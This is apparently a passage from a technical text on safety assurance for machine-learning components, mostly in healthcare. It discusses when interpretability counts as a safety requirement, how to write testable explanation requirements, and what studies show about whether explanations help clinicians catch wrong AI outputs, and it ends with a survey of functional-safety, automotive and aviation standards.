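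Transparency is a matter of degree, since even a decision tree becomes hard to follow when it has hundreds of inputs. The terms are also used inconsistently. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), a report by the UK's medical-device regulator on a workshop it held that March, describes some users who want both "explainability", meaning why a model gave an output, and "interpretability", meaning how the model works. The report is not formal policy, and other writers use the two words interchangeably. A requirement that uses either word without defining it may therefore mean one thing to the developer and another to the clinician.

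### Three uses, with different places in the safety case

An explanation can help an operator reject a wrong output before it does harm. In the eye clinic, this would raise *c*, the share of wrong referrals that clinicians catch. Interpretability is an operational safety requirement if the safety case relies on people catching errors and they would catch too few without an explanation. A local explanation is usually the right kind, because the operator is deciding about one patient or one journey.

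Developers use explanations to find faults. For example, they can look for the training examples that most influenced a model's mistakes and ask medical experts to check only those labels. After the developers correct the labels and retrain the model, patients benefit even if no clinician ever sees an explanation. Here the safety requirement is the limit on wrong outputs, and the explanation is part of the evidence that the model meets it. If the team commits in the safety case to reviewing explanations after every retraining, that commitment is a requirement on the development process, and the deployed component does not need to explain anything.

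Investigators want explanations after someone has been harmed. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists accident investigators, courts and insurers among the people who may need one. Such an explanation affects safety only if somebody uses it to correct the model, the interface or the way people work.

Investigators mostly need a good record of the component's operation that covers the inputs, the output, the model version, and what the operator saw. With this record they can generate an explanation months later, perhaps by a better method than existed at the time. Even an excellent explanation method is useless without the inputs, so a team that wants to support investigations should specify the record first.

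### Soft constraints in NHS guidance

In its 2023 supplement to AMLAS, NHS Digital calls performance metrics hard constraints, because they are quantitative, and calls properties such as trust soft constraints. It expects the criteria for soft constraints to be largely qualitative, so it wants engineers, clinicians and safety specialists to identify them together while writing the safety requirements. People also define these properties differently for different users. NHS Digital recommends considering interpretability and explainability explicitly, case by case. A team that decides to include either can add a branch to strategy S2.2 of the AMLAS argument.

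NHS Digital is less selective elsewhere in the same document. Its table of actions has a row for soft constraints that reads "Extend S2.2", without conditions. In its advice on hazard analysis, it says there is now a need to derive safety requirements from interpretability, explainability and fairness. Someone who read only these passages might add an interpretability branch for every healthcare model. The case-by-case advice fits Note 7 better because it allows that interpretability may not be a safety requirement for a given model.

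The distinction between hard and soft constraints reflects how easily a team can measure a property, not how much the property affects safety. The distinction is less sharp if the team measures what people do instead of measuring the model. For example, interpretability has no unit, but a hospital can count how many wrong recommendations its doctors reject.

The supplement followed Laher, Brackstone and colleagues' appraisal of AMLAS, *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022). They questioned two manufacturers in three one-hour online workshops each. One manufacturer's system acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other's identifies patients likely to need unplanned care.

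Both manufacturers inferred safety mainly from performance metrics. Neither explicitly derived its ML safety requirements from system safety requirements, although AMLAS prescribes this. Interpretability was the only other type of ML safety requirement they discussed, and one manufacturer suggested separating it from explainability. Laher and colleagues concluded that teams should judge soft constraints by their effect on human factors, and pointed to the usability standard IEC 62366 for help. They also warned that meeting these constraints might reduce performance.

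This is useful evidence about how two companies worked, but the sample is small, and several of the researchers came from health-technology companies or from York itself. The workshops tested whether manufacturers found AMLAS sensible and thought they could follow it, but nobody wrote an interpretability requirement or checked whether one made patients safer.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, goes further and proposes explanations as routine evidence throughout NHS safety work. Two standards govern that work: DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. The proposal adds five checkpoints to their existing documents:

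- During hazard identification, the team uses global explanations to look for bias and over-reliance on particular inputs, and enters what it finds in the hazard log.
- During validation, it uses local explanations to check individual predictions against clinical reasoning.
- During clinical evaluation, clinicians judge whether they can understand and use the explanations.
- Before release, the team summarises the findings in the safety case and links them to the controls on each risk.
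- After deployment, it monitors whether the explanations change over time, which may mean that the model has begun to rely on different inputs.

Only the clinical evaluation directly concerns whether an operator can use an explanation. The other checkpoints mainly produce evidence about the model, so a team could adopt them without making interpretability a safety requirement. Gigiu treats this evidence as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and says it should not replace tests of performance, bias and safety.

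Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis alert. The explanations showed that the model relied too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and respiratory rate, creating a hazard that it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. After the simulated team added data and retrained the model, the balance between inputs improved. However, the example includes no detection rates, so it does not show that the retrained model missed fewer patients. Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework in a live NHS setting.

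### An argument for the eye clinic's tissue map

A team that adds interpretability to its safety case can use a reusable argument by Ward and Habli, which starts from the claim that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Ward and Habli apply it to DeepMind's retinal system, in which one neural network turns a scan into a tissue map and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral.

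| Part of the argument | What the team has to show | Ward and Habli's answer for the retinal system |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The explanation is of the right type and faithful to the system | Clinicians also identify the tissues before making a diagnosis, and the map is a real step in the system's processing |
| Time | It arrives when people need it | The map comes with every diagnosis |
| Setting | People can get it where they work | Clinicians can see it in the retinal clinic |
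| Audience | It reaches the right people | It is for retinal clinicians |
| Format | They can understand it | It is a map of tissues that they already know how to read |

Each part can fail separately. An accurate map does not help the clinician if only the engineers can open it, or if it appears after the clinician has sent the patient home. An autonomous car may need to produce explanations only after an incident, so the right time and audience would be different.

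The argument for faithfulness holds only at the level of the whole system, because the map shows what passes between the two networks but not how either one works internally. If the map shows fluid that the diagnosis doesn't account for, the clinician can notice the mismatch. But if the first network failed to mark the fluid, the map and the diagnosis may agree and both be wrong. Only a comparison with the original scan would reveal that error, so the clinic should require its software to show the scan beside the map.

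A team that relies on the map being faithful has to check the image on the screen as well as the system's design. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) tested the retinal system with a display that averaged five versions of the map from the first network. An average can hide disagreement among the versions, and it may not be exactly what the second network used.

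The larger gap is that all five parts could be true while clinicians still accept most of the wrong referrals. Ward and Habli cite the map itself and the structure of the system as evidence. This supports the claim that clinicians have something they can understand, but it does not show how many errors they catch, which the hazard analysis requires. Ward and Habli say that teams must evaluate how relevant and satisfactory an explanation is, which allows for such evidence, but the worked example does not include it.

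### Explanations as evidence: taking patients off a ventilator

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues use explanations as evidence about a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient faces more discomfort and a higher risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction "is timely", which would need a number before anyone could verify it.

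The researchers chose a neural network over more transparent models because it was better at distinguishing patients who were ready from those who were not. It scored 0.923 on the scale used for the sepsis models, while logistic regression scored 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They then used three post-hoc methods, each to support a different claim in the safety argument.

The first claim was that they had chosen the training data with safety in mind. They were unsure whether to include patients whose breathing tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours, because doctors might have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test case on which the two disagreed. The patient needed to stay on the ventilator, but the network trained with these patients predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

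To find out why, they estimated how much each training example had influenced the error. If *L* is the model's error on an example, *z* is a training example and *t* is the test case, the influence of *z* on *t* is

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*).

The gradients ∇*L*(*t*) and ∇*L*(*z*) show how the error on each example would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. *H* describes the curvature of the total training error and determines how far the parameters would move if *z* counted for slightly more in training. A positive result means giving *z* more weight would increase the error on *t*. The formula avoids retraining the network for every example removed.

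Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were patients with failed removals. Among the most influential examples, such patients did more harm than good, so the researchers left them out. The analysis gives a reasonable explanation of one error, but the researchers had chosen that case because the networks disagreed on it, so it is weak evidence of how often the exclusion helps.

A second method, which ranked the inputs by their average importance across the whole dataset, supported the claim that the predictions rested on clinically relevant information. The highest-ranked inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the proportion of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. Clinicians and published checklists supported this ranking. However, the model could still rely on something irrelevant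 for a small group of patients without this showing in the average.

To test the claim that the model is robust, the researchers used counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case that produce a different prediction. The model gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. In all three counterfactuals generated for her, at least five inputs had to change before the model predicted that she was ready to come off the ventilator. That suggests a small error in one measurement would not reverse the prediction. But there may be an easier way to reverse it that the search did not find, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust.

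They call the resulting safety argument partial. It leaves data quality and the technical correctness of the software undeveloped, and they expect that a real deployment would often need clinical trials as well. They also give general reasons for not relying on explanations alone. Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and published comparisons give conflicting results on which are reliable. Post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful one could replace it. Explanations also describe what a model does without showing that it is right to do so, and clinicians still have to judge that.

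These explanations are evidence for other requirements, so the deployed model need not show them to doctors. Jia and colleagues suggest that doctors might also use counterfactuals at the bedside to see what would have to change before a patient was ready, though they had not tried this in practice. Bedside use would create a separate hazard, because a doctor might mistake a list of altered inputs for a treatment plan.

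### Rewriting "the model shall be interpretable"

Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to use explanations to catch the ventilator model's wrong predictions. "The model shall be interpretable" would be a poor requirement, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the model met it. According to MHRA, the guide BS/AAMI 34971 defines explainability as presenting the important factors in a decision in a way that humans can understand, but explanations could meet that definition without helping doctors make better decisions.

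A testable requirement specifies the user, the decision, the hazard and a measured outcome. The user here is an intensive-care doctor, the decision is whether to remove the breathing tube, and the main hazard is removing it too early. The threshold for the measured outcome should come from the hazard analysis. In an illustrative case, if 60 of every 1,000 predictions of readiness are wrong and the hospital can tolerate at most 15 premature removals as a result, the doctors must reject at least 45 of those 60 predictions, or 75%.

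They could meet that target by rejecting every prediction, which would keep patients on ventilators for too long. The requirement therefore needs a second limit. If the hospital can tolerate 47 delays among the 940 correct predictions, doctors may wrongly reject no more than 5% of them. The requirement becomes:

> When the model wrongly predicts that a patient is ready to come off the ventilator, intensive-care doctors who see the prediction and its explanation shall reject it in at least 75% of cases, to prevent premature removal of the breathing tube. They shall reject no more than 5% of correct predictions of readiness.

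The hospital can test this in a simulation by planting wrong predictions among correct ones. If it plants 100, a pass mark of 75 rejections would be too low, because doctors with a true rejection rate of only 70% would pass about one time in six. With a pass mark of 83, doctors with a true rate of 75% or lower would pass less than 5% of the time. These figures hold only if the 100 decisions are independent, so the hospital should spread them over many doctors and patients. Ten decisions each from ten doctors would give less information, because one careless doctor could account for ten of the results.

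The planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones. If they are absurd, doctors will reject them without needing an explanation. If they are much more common than in normal work, doctors may become unusually suspicious, which would inflate the result. The hospital can reduce this suspicion by mixing the errors with a large number of correct predictions and not telling doctors how many errors there are.

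Half the doctors should do the same test without the explanations. If doctors reject 80% of the wrong predictions either way, the 75% requirement still stands, but the explanations are not needed to meet it. If they reject 60% without explanations and 85% with them, the safety case depends on the explanations. The team can then derive requirements for the component, such as showing an explanation with every prediction of readiness before the doctor records a decision. If doctors do worse with the explanations, the hospital should change or remove them. This could happen, since optometrists in a study by Carmichael and colleagues agreed less often with the system's correct diagnoses when they also saw its tissue map.

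The 75% threshold applies to the wider system, like the nurses' response rate in the sepsis example. The developer can still verify that the software produces an explanation in time and that the explanation is faithful.

A test of this kind covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant, and an explanation might fail or succeed on errors that the test left out. Ward and Habli's argument is most useful here, because it gives some reason to expect the test result to carry over to new cases if the explanation is faithful, arrives at the right time and takes a form that doctors understand. The test result and the argument support each other, and a safety case that relies on doctors needs both.

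### When the explanation is itself a hazard

An unfaithful explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. For example, the ventilator model might predict readiness because of an odd combination of machine settings, while the explanation given is that the patient is alert and needs little extra oxygen. Both statements are true and are good reasons to remove the tube, so the doctor accepts the prediction, even though the model didn't base it on them. Without an explanation, the doctor might have examined the patient more carefully.

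Explanations can have high average fidelity and still misrepresent the model when its output is wrong. Suppose that a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the real one in 94% of cases. If 6% of the real model's outputs are wrong, the disagreements could fall on exactly those cases. The explanations would then be unreliable whenever the doctor needed them to spot an error. A team should therefore measure fidelity separately on wrong outputs, using test cases with known right answers.

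Even high-fidelity explanations, which closely match the model's output, can mislead users. Ward and Habli cite research on three ways this can happen. The explanations may not capture causes. Several very different explanations may fit the model equally well, with no way to choose among them. An explanation may also change considerably after a tiny change in the input, so that two nearly identical patients appear to have the same score for different reasons.

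The way an explanation is presented can add to the danger. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will place unjustified trust in explanations that look more rigorous and complete than they are. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that too little detail could lead to blind trust and too much could overwhelm users. They favoured a short summary that users could expand, and wanted the system to show what it had left out.

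These problems call for requirements on the explanation itself, as well as any requirement to provide one. The explanation is one of the component's outputs, so the team should trace its errors to hazards too. For the ventilator model, the team might set a minimum fidelity for explanations of wrong predictions and limit how much explanations may differ between nearly identical patients. It might also require the software to withhold any explanation that fails an automatic check and tell the doctor that none is available. Because an old explanation may not describe a retrained model, the team has to regenerate and retest the explanations after every update.

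A transparent model avoids the problem of fidelity because people can inspect the model itself, so some researchers think that safety-critical work should use only transparent models. MHRA reports a similar view from its earlier work, in which it called the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy a myth. In the ventilator case, though, the network outscored the transparent models, so choosing one of those models would have meant a lower score on those data. The hospital could settle the choice by having doctors use each model in the same simulation, the transparent model with its workings on display and the network with post-hoc explanations. It would then count the tubes that doctors would remove too early or too late with each.

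## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

A safety case that relies on explanations to raise *c*, the share of wrong outputs that people catch, makes a factual claim about how people behave. Experiments have often found that explanations make people accept more of a model's advice, but there is much less evidence that they help people reject wrong advice.

### The comparison that tests the claim

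As in the test proposed for the ventilator model, two groups should get the same advice on the same cases, but only one should see the explanations. Comparing people who get explained advice with people who get no advice would mostly measure the value of the advice. A third group without advice is still useful because it shows how many of the mistakes people would have made on their own.

Researchers then have to score correct and wrong advice separately. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice (1 − *c* in the eye-clinic example), and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice (*o*). An explanation that exposes errors should raise *c* without raising *o* much, while one that only persuades people to accept the advice lowers both.

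Average accuracy combines the two, and when the component is rarely wrong, it depends far more on *o* than on *c*. Anything that makes people agree with the component more often can then raise their average accuracy, even if they catch fewer errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave them advice that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Independently of that, some saw two further assessments by the system, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical specifications alone.

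| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| No separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and all of the gain came from cases where the advice was correct. Participants rejected wrong advice slightly less often when they saw explanations, but this difference could easily be chance. The uncertainty interval for the rejection rate runs from roughly 32% to 44%, so explanations may have helped people catch wrong advice a little, but even at 44% participants would have accepted more than half of it.

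In the separate assessments, average accuracy rose by about 2 points, which could be chance, but the average hid a significant drop in how many wrong recommendations participants rejected. If accepting a wrong output did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, this display would have made the outcome worse. The ratio is far higher in many safety-critical systems.

Satisfaction and trust are even weaker substitutes, since people can like an explanation that misled them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident when they saw explanations, but no more accurate than with the AI prediction alone. Another common flaw is testing only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this to keep the study short, so its favourable result cannot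 show whether explanations help people catch errors.

### Two studies of clinicians from 2023

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Every participant saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, and half also saw image-based explanations.

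Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it as follows:

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations clearly showed the biased model attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians who saw them were only 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw the biased predictions alone (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations might therefore have slightly reduced accuracy or restored nearly two-thirds of what the biased predictions had taken away. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

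In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor reviewed 16 patients on a computer and prescribed intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no recommendation, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the inputs that had mattered most.

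The AI recommendation alone shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with the doses they chose without it. With an explanation, the shift was 85 ml per hour. For the second drug, the shift was the same with and without an explanation. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict whether they followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't rely on a questionnaire to measure how explanations affect prescribing.

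This study measured how far doctors followed the advice, not whether they caught errors, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients with enough certainty to score the answers. Explaining the advice with a simple list of inputs made little difference to how far doctors followed it. The study does not show whether a better explanation would have helped them recognise a dangerous dose.

### Language-model explanations for radiologists

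Lists of inputs and highlighted images are crude explanations. A large language model can write out its reasons instead. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the best result for explanations among clinicians. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

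Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The separate scores do not support that conclusion well. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% of cases with the plain output. Part of the gain may also have come from better diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which every format was equally right or equally wrong. GPT-4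 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so they could raise their average just by agreeing with it more.

More worryingly, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, although considering several possible diagnoses is standard clinical practice and should guard against settling on one too early. These rates come from very few patients. GPT-4's step-by-step output was wrong in only 4 of the 20 cases, so the 30% figure comes from 23 radiologists' decisions about the same four patients.

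### What the reviews add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles with 7,706 participants. People given advice with explanations performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people given advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, that would be about one percentage point of accuracy. The difference was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it could have been due to chance, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.09. The analysis covers only average accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations raised *c*.

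*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Thirteen measured the effect of explanations on performance: five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. But two others found that explaining wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it.

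Some studies outside this group also found benefits. According to *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople reading radiology reports moved towards the correct answer after seeing explanations of wrong AI predictions, even when their own first answers had been wrong. von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) gave experts a global explanation, which describes a model's overall logic, before a series of prediction tasks. The experts got better at judging their own ability and at deciding which tasks to hand over to the AI, mainly when the explanation showed that the model's logic differed from their own. Deciding when to delegate is a different skill from spotting a wrong output, but the result suggests that global explanations may be worth including in training, even if they give little help at the moment of decision.

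### How an explanation can help, mislead or go unread

An explanation helps a person catch an error only if the person can check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. This may be why some kinds of explanation look more promising than others. A clinician can compare a tissue map with the original scan in seconds. A doctor who reads that the ventilator model relied on low sedation can confirm that the patient is lightly sedated, but still can't tell whether the model gave that fact too much weight.

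Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong outputs. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. When they had a reason to reconsider, they switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they were somewhat able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Among people without AI experience who read text explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%, so they could barely tell the difference. Length alone may persuade people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

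The used-car experiment found a similar effect without any text. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments from the photographs and the specifications agreed. They took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change participants' decisions.

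People may also ignore explanations. The intensive-care doctors took an average of 83 seconds per patient with an explanation and 79 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the accompanying reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%), although some may have known the answer already. Time pressure could make people more likely to ignore explanations. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit harmed clinicians' diagnoses when they worked alone but not when they had AI advice, because they relied on the advice more. The experiment did not show whether hurried clinicians skip explanations, so that idea remains plausible but poorly tested.

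These effects can cancel out. Suppose, with invented figures, that clinicians catch 40 of every 100 wrong outputs without explanations. Now add explanations that reveal the mistake in 20 of the 100 cases and look convincing in the other 80. Clinicians read half of the explanations. When they read a revealing one, they always reject the output, but a convincing one lowers the chance of rejection from 40% to 30%. The number of errors caught is then

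10 + 4 + 12 + 16 = 42,

where the terms are revealing explanations that clinicians read, revealing ones they skipped, convincing ones they read, and convincing ones they skipped. A trial would probably report no effect, although the explanations had exposed some errors and concealed others. If only 10 of the 100 explanations revealed the mistake, clinicians would catch fewer errors than with no explanations at all. A team that finds no average effect should therefore look at which errors the explanations expose, since it may be able to show them only for those kinds of case.

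A team can also test whether users read the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers replaced some explanations with randomly shuffled ones without telling the doctors. If doctors accept as many recommendations with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the explanations are not helping them check the recommendations.

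### Do other measures work better?

One alternative is to show how certain the model is. This helps only if the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well and the person can do better than the model on the uncertain cases. Jackson and colleagues found just two clinical studies of certainty displays. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI reported high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking.

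The way a language model's uncertainty is displayed affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. When uncertainty was marked on the relations between statements, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the display instead. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedging answers with vague wording lowered acceptance in general but did not improve accuracy.

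Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such designs have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have. But it cites a study of 373 participants making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which all three forcing designs tested failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating, so busy staff may look for ways around them.

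Medical evidence for having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's advice is thin and partly unfavourable. The only study of the question in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation *before* making their own assessment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated ward prescribed first but still changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Recording the first judgement is useful even so, because the hospital can then count how often doctors abandon a correct decision after seeing the AI's advice.

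A component can also withhold doubtful advice, as SMIRK does when it rejects unfamiliar images. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who worked alone, with all of a model's predictions, or with the potentially harmful ones removed. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition that is present. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, then added some mistakes to those decisions. A component in real use has no access to the true diagnosis, so the benefit in practice depends on how well it can detect its own likely errors.

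Hiding the model's answers altogether also has a drawback. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's leading answers made them more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers avoided this imbalance, but their accuracy was 25 points lower on questions the model had right and not detectably different on those it had wrong.

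None of these measures is reliable enough to replace explanations as a default. One advantage of withholding advice, for a safety case, is that developers can use stored data to measure how many wrong outputs the component would suppress. They still have to test what people do when no advice appears.

### What a safety case can claim

In a safety case, the team can cite published evidence that people will accept a substantial share of wrong outputs. Until it has tested its own users, it should not assume that explanations will reduce that share. The cautious assumption is that *c* is the same with or without explanations, and the team should also check that explanations do not lower it.

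The team cannot use a value of *c* measured on another task, because the results vary too widely. Participants in the used-car experiment rejected about 40% of wrong advice, and the radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses in two of the three formats. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice on a skin condition. A hospital therefore needs at least the simulation described for the ventilator model before it relies on its doctors to catch errors.

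Such a simulation may still overstate or understate how well people catch errors in routine work. Participants know they are being watched, and they see wrong advice far more often than they would on a ward. The used-car experiment also made participants look at each listing for at least 20 seconds. These conditions probably make people more careful than usual. But a doctor in a vignette study can't examine the patient, order another test, see how the treatment is working or learn where the model tends to fail, any of which could help expose an error.

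Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians' use of the AI over time. The review also mentions real deployments where clinicians relied too little on the AI, rejecting recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Clinicians who over-rely on an AI in the laboratory may not do so on the ward, so the hospital has to measure after deployment how often they accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

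Measuring them takes a lot of data when the model is rarely wrong. To detect a rise in *c* from 40% to 50% with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a trial needs about 390 wrong outputs in each group. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, as in the eye-clinic example, that means nearly 10,000 patients with explanations and as many without. Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, but several using the same product could pool their records if each one logs the doctor's first judgement, the advice, the explanation on the screen and the final decision.

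## Do standards and laws in different sectors draw the line in the same place?

AMLAS is voluntary guidance, so a manufacturer that follows it usually also has to meet its sector's standards and the law. These may define a property such as security as part of safety, count it as a safety requirement only where it contributes to a hazard, as AMLAS does, or require it separately whether or not there is a hazard.

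### General functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a machine when somebody reaches into it. The main international document on AI in such equipment is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information and advice but sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI:

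- AI carries out part of a safety function.
- AI controls the equipment, and a conventional safety function keeps people safe.
- AI helps engineers to design or develop a safety function.

Suppose an ML model plans the movements of a robot arm, and a conventional light curtain cuts the power whenever a person comes near. The light curtain performs the safety function, so the planner's accuracy and interpretability are not safety matters as long as the curtain covers every hazard. It would not cover every hazard if the arm could drop a heavy part that rolled past it. If the manufacturer replaced the curtain with a camera and an ML person detector, every person the detector missed would be a safety matter. A team that used AMLAS to allocate safety requirements to components would reach the same conclusions.

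TR 5469's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is a technical specification, so it can set requirements. Engineers will use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. Part 3 gives examples and, according to BSI, includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Security therefore counts where it affects safety, much as it does in AMLAS. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so developers should check its status before citing it in a safety case.

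### Road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of AI elements. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, in which safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate design or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons".

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so some usability problems are part of road safety by definition. For example, a manufacturer could have foreseen that a driver would glance up for 0.2 seconds just to keep an attention monitor quiet. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, which car makers handle under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO's definition doesn't specifically mention explanations, so they count only if a missing or misleading one contributes to a hazard.

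The main changes for developers are in the evidence they must provide. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that teams must document the conditions in which an AI element can operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. If the makers of the stop-sign detector had tested it only in light fog, they would need to specify how the car recognises thicker fog and what it does then. The origin and quality of the training data also become part of the safety argument.

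### Aviation and space

In aviation, Pai treats a requirement as safety-related if it is linked to a failure condition, which is close to the AMLAS rule. But the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers information security, human factors and explainability whether or not they pass such a test. Its guidance on machine learning has separate parts for them, alongside the safety assessment.

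EASA also distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who needs it. One is information that makes an ML model understandable, and the other is information that shows a user how the system reached its results. For the airport sign detector, engineers might need to know why it misses signs in glare, while pilots need to know which sign set off a warning. A developer could meet either need without meeting the other, so the requirement "the detector shall be explainable" is too vague in aviation as well.

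In November 2025, EASA proposed guidance on how the aviation industry could meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International intend their joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to give developers a process for building ML components that can pass certification.

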